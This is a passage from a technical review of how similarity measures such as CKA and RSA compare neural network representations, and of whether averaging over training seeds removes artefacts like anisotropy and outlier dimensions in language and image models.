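Robustness to noise in the weights forced a network into the task-specific groups, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs did not. Noise in the outgoing weights is multiplied by the hidden activations, and noise in the incoming weights is multiplied by the outgoing weights, so a robust network has to keep its hidden activations and outgoing weights small. The proofs assume a linear network at its minimum error. Simulations extended the findings to non-linear networks, but it is unknown whether large language models end up in the task-specific groups.

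For models closer to practice, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), asked how much a model's predictions determine about its final representation. Their analysis covers models that assign each label or token $y$ a probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

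where $f(x)$ is the last-layer vector for the input and $g(y)$ is the vector for the label. GPT-2 and BERT have this form. An earlier theorem applies if the vectors are diverse enough to span the whole space. Two such models with identical probabilities for all inputs and labels then have representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. CCA would then give a perfect score, but CKA and RSA might not.

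Models with nearly identical predictions can still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that place every input close to its correct label but arrange the labels differently. As they lengthen the label vectors, both models become almost certain of the correct answer, and the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero. Lengthening the vectors doesn't change the models' representations, and no linear map takes one model's representations close to the other's. Their predictions differ mainly in how they rank the unlikely labels, which barely affects KL divergence.

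Some pairs of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also performed about equally well but had clearly different representations. The researchers also define a stricter distance that compares the log-probabilities of all labels, including unlikely ones, and prove that a small value guarantees similar representations. The proofs allow $f$ and $g$ to be any functions, so they show what is possible, not how often training produces it. They still show that a low similarity score between two equally accurate models may reflect a real difference in their representations rather than an artefact.

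### Can a corrected score recover what the task requires?

*Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Nayebi, is more optimistic. It splits the table of similarities between inputs into a part that the network's function requires and a part that could be different without any effect on the next layer:

$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\gamma_j\,f_jf_j^\top+\sum_k\eta_k\,u_ku_k^\top$$

Each $f_j$ lists the values of one essential unit over all inputs, and each $u_k$ does the same for a redundant unit whose effects cancel out. The weights $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_k$ depend on the scale of each unit and the number of copies. Both can vary freely between networks that compute the same function, and the redundant part can dominate the raw score.

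The simpler of two corrections drops the redundant units and gives each essential unit one equal vote:

$$R_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{f_jf_j^\top}{\|f_j\|^2}$$

In the earlier example, where 1,000 copies of one coordinate lowered CKA to 0.11, this correction would restore the score to 1. The other correction weights each unit by the size of its activations times the size of its outgoing weights. A unit with large activations but near-zero outgoing weights then adds little to the similarity score, which is close to what a researcher would want for outliers like OPT's.

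The paper proves that the simpler correction gives a perfect RSA score for two networks that agree up to a linear map both before and after a non-linear step. The proof also requires that the networks be reduced to their essential units, that these units use either ReLU or softplus activation, and that the task be hard enough for the units to affect the next layer. Networks with the same function must also have the same essential units, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi derive this last condition from an assumption that can fail in architectures with shared weights or residual connections.

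Residual connections seriously limit this correction. The contextual embeddings in most studies of anisotropy come from a Transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. According to the theory, the attention and feed-forward parts that write to the stream have privileged coordinates, but the stream itself does not. The correction therefore doesn't apply directly to the activations in which the dominant dimensions distort similarity measures. A researcher would also have to identify the essential units first, and the paper leaves empirical tests to future work.

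### Tests for a particular case

None of these results settles the matter in general, so a researcher has to use ablation to test whether the model uses the structure that a given correction removes. For a centred measure, this means fixing the component at its mean, separately for each type of token if the sample mixes several, and comparing the model's performance before and after. Ablating random directions is a weak control because they usually have little variance. A fairer control is a random change that moves the activations as far as the ablation does. The performance measure should also fit the question, since overall perplexity may hardly change even if the model can no longer tell two senses of a word apart.

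Probing shows what the dominant structure encodes. A researcher can train one classifier on the removed component and another on the remainder. If the first can predict the property under study, the correction deletes part of the signal. In Dang and Ngo's three models, the first classifier would probably separate the two classes almost perfectly. If it predicts only text length or token frequency, the correction does little harm to a study of meaning. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Lampinen and colleagues decoded the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network.

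The remaining test is whether the corrected score predicts behaviour better than the raw one. This requires a set of models whose answers differ, such as those used by Ding and colleagues and the ReSi benchmark to compare similarity measures. If removing the dominant direction strengthens the correlation between similarity and behaviour, the direction was mostly noise for predicting behaviour.

Which similarity measure best tracks behaviour can depend on the models being compared. *Contravariance Theory* predicts that, among networks that perform a hard task well, a linear regression from one network's activations to another's should track behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues (2024) found the reverse, but many of their networks had random weights and performed poorly, so the prediction still needs to be tested on capable networks.

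## Which artefacts averaging over seeds removes

A researcher who has evidence that a dominant direction is irrelevant to a question can remove it by averaging over several pre-training runs only if it differs from run to run. The average keeps whatever all the runs have in common, including any artefact that the training data, the architecture or the test inputs produce every time.

### How averaging can strengthen a false match

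Suppose a researcher compares two families of language models, one trained on news and one on fiction, and computes an RDM for each run. In every RDM, one part of the variance is signal, the structure under study. Another part is an artefact that appears in every run of both families, and two parts are noise peculiar to the run. Suppose also that the two families' signals are unrelated, so the correct similarity is zero. Averaging the RDMs of $K$ runs in each family divides the variance of the noise by $K$ and leaves the signal and the artefact as they were. The correlation between the two averages is then

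$$r_K=\frac{\text{artefact}}{\text{signal}+\text{artefact}+\text{noise}/K}=\frac{1}{1+1+2/K}$$

| Runs in each average | Correlation between two averages from the same family | Correlation between the two families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With ten runs, the averages are highly reliable, but less than half of their variance is signal. The false match between the families has grown from 0.25 to 0.45 and become more stable. If the noise is independent across the cells of the RDM, the correlation varies less than half as much across sets of seeds as it did with single runs.

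Averaging the scores instead of the RDMs avoids the growth, but the average correlation between single runs of the two families stays at 0.25 when it should be zero. More runs only narrow the confidence interval around 0.25. A permutation baseline would not reveal the problem either, because shuffling the inputs also removes the correlation that the artefact produces.

Repeated runs are more useful here as a reference for comparing families. Two single runs from the same family correlate at 0.50, and two from different families at 0.25. The artefact contributes 0.25 to both figures, so the difference between them, 0.25, is the signal's share of the variance. With ten-run averages, the difference is 0.45. This gap shows that the families differ in more than noise, which can't be inferred from the correlation between families alone. The subtraction works only if the artefact is equally strong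 in both families.

### An artefact that depends on the seed

The best evidence for run-specific artefacts comes from image models. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied grids of CKA scores between all pairs of a network's layers. If a network is very deep or wide for its amount of training data, a long stretch of consecutive layers may have high CKA with one another, which appears as a block in the grid. These layers share a first principal component that accounts for most of their variance. But the representations in these layers are very different between two networks that differ only in their seed.

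To explain this, the researchers trained image classifiers of many depths and widths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of tissue scans, with ten seeds for each design. They calculated each test image's value on the first principal component. Most values were small, but a few images had values orders of magnitude larger than the median, and those images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another.

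Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the role of colour with artificial images, each filled with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. In the first network, plain blue produced even larger activations than the original photograph, while plain white produced much smaller ones. The second network showed the opposite pattern. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the block in all three runs they examined, and in one run 1% was enough.

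Expanding CKA into principal components shows why the seeds seem so different. If the first component holds nearly all the variance in each network, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the two networks' values for the images on that component. Suppose 5% of the images dominate in one run and a different 5% in the other, and that in each run the dominant images share one value and the rest share another. The correlation is then $-0.05/0.95$, or −0.053, and its square is 0.003. The two networks would look unrelated even if they represented the other 90% of the images identically.

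Averaging over seeds weakens this artefact in RDMs but does not remove it from CKA grids. The block appears in the CKA grid of every affected run, so an average of ten grids still contains it. An RDM records which images stand apart, and these differ between runs. In one run the blue images are far from the rest, and in another the white ones are, so averaging the RDMs weakens both patterns.

But it doesn't necessarily cancel them. Suppose the artefact in each run is one of $m$ equally likely patterns, each with a variance of 1 and uncorrelated with the others. The average of $K$ RDMs then contains an artefact with an expected variance of

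$$\frac{1}{K}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\frac{1}{m}$$

With two possible patterns, such as blue and white, averaging ten runs leaves a variance of 0.55. If this artefact replaces the common one in the worked example, averaging still raises the correlation between the two families from about 0.13 to 0.29. With ten possible patterns, averaging raises it only from 0.03 to 0.07. Averaging therefore works well only if the artefact can take many different patterns across seeds.

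The block isn't necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first principal component held more than 20% of a layer's variance. This eliminated the block and made networks with different seeds more similar. Accuracy did not fall, and on CIFAR-100 it rose by up to about one percentage point. All these results come from image classifiers that are large relative to their training sets. Nguyen and colleagues leave language models to future work, so it is unclear whether the blocks that Cheng and colleagues found in them have a similar origin.

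### Causes of anisotropy that a new seed leaves in place

Most of the causes that researchers have proposed for anisotropy in language models lie in parts of the training procedure that do not depend on the seed. As Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) recount in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Gao and colleagues (2019) attributed it to rare and unused tokens. Let $h$ be the vector from which the model predicts the next token, $w_v$ the output vector of token $v$, and $p_v$ the probability that the model gives it. The gradient of the usual training loss $L$ is

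$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v}=\big(p_v-\mathbf 1[v\text{ is the correct token}]\big)\,h$$

If a token never occurs in the training text, the second term is always zero, and every step moves $w_v$ slightly in the direction of $-h$. Over many steps, the vectors of all such tokens drift in a common direction, away from the average $h$. A new seed can change that direction, but the same tokens remain rare, so the drift should recur. Godey and colleagues report that Biś and colleagues (2021) found that subtracting the average vector makes the space almost isotropic. Centring would then remove this artefact, but averaging over seeds would not.

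Rare tokens can't be the whole explanation for anisotropy. Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine of random pairs in models that read characters or bytes, which should largely avoid the problem of rare tokens, and all of them were strongly anisotropic in at least one layer. Several models trained on speech or images were too. The speech models had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. However, two vision Transformers had low values, and most convolutional vision networks were nearly isotropic.

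Frequent tokens could also cause dominant dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found that outlier values correlate with token frequency, but this does not establish causation, so they also pre-trained three medium-sized BERT models from the same initial weights on differently prepared text. They varied how often the separator token appeared and, in the third model's text, replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. The table shows each model's MNLI accuracy after fine-tuning, with and without the outlier dimension whose removal lowers accuracy most.

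| Pre-training text | Outlier dimensions | Full model | Without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 281 and 378 | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 378 | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens often replaced by rare ones | 353 and 362 | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model depended much less on its outliers, as the frequency explanation predicts. But it was also a worse model, which may have reduced the effect, and each kind of text had only one run. If frequency is a cause, its effect should recur across seeds, because a different seed or data order doesn't change how common each token is.

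Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in a protein model or in the speech model wav2vec, both of which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 items. Godey and colleagues found anisotropy in wav2vec 2.0. The two results are compatible because Puccetti and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier only if removing it caused unusual damage, and a model can be anisotropic without any such dimension.

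Positional embeddings, the vectors that some models add to the input to mark each token's position, are another candidate. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that the dominant dimensions of BERT and RoBERTa already stand out in some of these vectors. Setting those dimensions to zero made the contextual embeddings close to isotropic. The researchers then pre-trained RoBERTa twice on English Wikipedia, with and without positional embeddings. Dimension 81 held the largest value in 82.56% of the vectors from the model with positional embeddings, while no such dimension appeared in the model without them.

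This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the positional embeddings also prevented the model from learning word order. Its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the normal version, and a model that has learned so little may lack outliers for other reasons. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) finds no major outlier dimensions in multilingual BERT, which has positional embeddings, so these embeddings are not enough to produce outliers on their own, though they could still contribute. Any contribution should recur across seeds, since every run uses the same positional scheme.

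Godey and colleagues identify self-attention itself as a cause of anisotropy. They fed random sequences to an untrained Transformer block with BERT's usual initial weights, and added the same vector to every input to create a common mean. The outputs were slightly more anisotropic than the inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. As the vector grew longer, attention concentrated on fewer tokens.

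A short calculation shows how a common mean can do this. Attention compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another. Write the query of token $i$ as $\bar q+a_i$ and the key of token $j$ as $\bar k+c_j$, where $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are averages over all tokens. Their inner product is

$$\bar q\cdot\bar k+a_i\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot c_j+a_i\cdot c_j$$

Softmax converts the scores of token $i$ into weights, and adding the same amount to the score for every $j$ doesn't change those weights. The first two terms therefore have no effect. The third can become large when queries share a large mean, and because it doesn't depend on $i$, it directs every token's attention to the same few positions.

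In checkpoints from MultiBERTs seed 0, Godey and colleagues found that the average query and average key came to point in similar or opposite directions while attention sharpened. By the calculation above, that alignment alone would not sharpen attention, so differences between keys must also play a part. They examined only this seed, but a pressure towards sharp attention would come from the architecture and the task, which other seeds share.

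Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, which contradicts the claim that self-attention must produce anisotropy. Similarity scores on these models can still be misleading, because a small share of tokens with enormous activations can hold most of the variance, and so determine most of a CKA score, even when the average cosine is close to zero.

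The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects dominant dimensions. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model with different strengths $\lambda$ of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling $\lambda$ would roughly halve the peak.

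McClendon and colleagues also cite Elhage and colleagues, who attribute the alignment of outliers with single coordinates to Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each coordinate's updates separately. Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without Adam and avoided the usual outliers. All runs in a typical seed study use the same optimiser settings, so averaging over them would not remove an artefact those settings produce.

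### What recurs when only the seed changes

Two runs with different seeds may be equally anisotropic but differ in which coordinate dominates or in which inputs produce large activations. Few studies have measured these properties directly across seeds, and they cover some more than others.

*MultiContrievers* (2024) has the broadest comparison of the amount of anisotropy across seeds. It describes 25 text-retrieval models, each developed from a different MultiBERTs model, and an appendix reports the cosines between vectors for 1,000 random biographies. The reported range is 0.02 to 0.58 for MultiBERTs seed 13 and 0.28 to 0.32 for the other models. If these ranges describe the spread within each model, as the accompanying plot of means and variances suggests, they all centre on about 0.30. The average cosine would then be about the same in every run, and seed 13 would differ only in how widely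 its cosines vary.

That exception matters for similarity scores because an unusual spread can change an RDM even if the average cosine is normal. The retrieval model built from seed 13 also failed on standard search tests, although its training had looked normal. It failed again each time it was retrained, including twice with the data in a different order. Seeds 10 and 23 produced longer vectors than the other seeds, with about five times as much variation in length, which would affect Euclidean RDMs in particular.

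These measurements are of vectors for whole texts, and averaging or other pooling can change how anisotropic such vectors are. No comparable measurement is known for individual tokens across all 25 MultiBERTs models, or across the ten runs at any size in PolyPythias. That the average cosine is repeatedly near 0.30 is therefore good evidence about one type of model and one type of text, but not about language models in general.

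The evidence about coordinates is clearer. McClendon and colleagues took the token with the largest activations and compared its three largest coordinates, or channels, across three runs of Pythia-410m and across two runs of their own model. The table also lists the outliers that Puccetti and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found in BERT and RoBERTa. The definitions of an outlier differ, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

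| Model | Run | Dominant coordinates, in numerical order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | default | 130, 357, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | seed 1 | 27, 110, 345 |
| Pythia-410m | seed 2 | 216, 424, 584 |
| 51-million-parameter model | seed 1337 | 207, 308, 399 |
| 51-million-parameter model | seed 2024 | 114, 263, 399 |
| BERT-base | original | 308, 381 |
| BERT-base | MultiBERTs seed 1 | 218, 674 |
| RoBERTa-base | original | 77, 588 |
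| RoBERTa-base | pre-trained by Luo and colleagues | 81 |

The Pythia runs share no coordinate, and neither do the two versions of BERT or of RoBERTa, although those versions also differ somewhat in training. Luo and colleagues likewise note that different initial weights gave their models different outlier dimensions. One would expect this if all coordinates start out alike. The only match, coordinate 399 in the small model, would occur by chance in just under 2% of such comparisons.

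A match between two models can therefore indicate that they share weights. Sun and colleagues found the massive activations of Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B in the same coordinate, 2070, and concluded that the developers may have built the second model from the first. By contrast, *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) examined attention weights and found that coordinate 3840 stood out in all 32 layers of LLaMA-1-7B and coordinate 1512 in all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B. That study compared different models rather than different seeds.

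The position of the outlier coordinate depends on more than the initial weights. Of the three BERT models that Puccetti and colleagues trained from the same starting point, two had an outlier at 378 despite the change in separators, but the model with altered token frequencies had its outliers elsewhere. Within a run, the outlier positions settle early. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Averaging over later checkpoints from one run would therefore keep the same coordinates, so it can't replace averaging over new seeds.

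The dominant dimension can differ between runs without affecting RDMs or CKA. If every run has a dominant dimension with a large value for the first token, first tokens are far from the rest in every RDM and in the average RDM, whether that dimension is 357 or 424. However, a researcher who corrects for the dominant dimension by deleting it has to identify it again in every run.

The effect of extreme values on an averaged RDM depends on whether they occur for the same inputs in every run, and the evidence on this is the most limited. Different models have extreme values at similar but not identical inputs. These are usually first tokens and full stops, but Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at the numerals "0" and "2" in LLaMA2-70B. McClendon and colleagues report that changing only the seed could change the position of the affected token, the number of dominant coordinates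 and the layer where those coordinates first appeared.

They don't report how often the position changed. If the first token is extreme in nine runs out of ten, the artefact is almost fully common and averaging will preserve it. If the runs are divided among several positions, the formula for alternative patterns applies, and averaging will weaken the artefact. Within a run, the three largest coordinates stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text, but this doesn't show whether another seed would make the same tokens extreme.

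### Changes that can expose a recurring artefact

A researcher can find an artefact that survives a new seed only by changing whatever produces it. The next table lists the main options, which follow from the proposed causes. Researchers have tested only some of them experimentally.

| What the researcher changes | Artefacts this can expose | Artefacts likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | a chance preference for some inputs; an arbitrary coordinate | effects of token frequency, position, attention and optimiser |
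| Data order | chance preferences that depend on the order of training examples | effects of token frequency, position, attention and optimiser |
| Vocabulary or token frequencies | drift caused by rare tokens; outliers tied to common tokens | effects of position and attention |
| Positional scheme | outliers that come from added position vectors | effects of token frequency; attention to the first token |
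| Architecture or optimiser | effects of self-attention; outliers aligned with coordinates | artefacts of the test inputs, such as text length |
| Input set | artefacts tied to a known property, such as length, position or frequency | a mean common to all inputs; effects of unknown properties |

Separating the first two rows requires runs that share initial weights but differ in data order, and runs that share data order but differ in initial weights. Neither MultiBERTs nor PolyPythias provides these. Nguyen and colleagues think that initial weights and data order both contribute to the differences between their image models. They also found that the dominant images kept changing long after the block had appeared in the CKA grid, so a few early training steps did not determine which images dominated.

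Changing the positional scheme exposes only artefacts that depend on the old scheme. In a model that predicts the next token, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. It can therefore attract attention whether or not the model adds a position vector to it. Pythia, which marks position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding vectors to the input, also develops massive activations.

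A change of architecture is harder to interpret, because it can alter the signal too. If the similarity between two model families drops after a researcher replaces self-attention with convolutions, the lost similarity may have come from an artefact of attention or from a real feature that convolutional networks don't learn. If the similarity stays high, it can't depend on self-attention, but it could still come from the test inputs, which are the same for both architectures.

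Changing the inputs is the easiest option, since it needs no new training. Suppose the common artefact in the worked example is text length. If the researcher repeats the comparison on texts of equal length, the artefact's variance falls to zero, and so does the correlation between the two ten-run averages, which had been 0.45. If the families had shared a real representation of topic, the correlation would remain, provided the new texts still cover different topics. The researcher can likewise control for token position by comparing only tokens at the same position, and for frequency by comparing only words that are about equally common in the training text.

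If length and topic vary together in the collection, matching may leave too few topics to compare. Adding seeds cannot solve that problem because it requires different texts.
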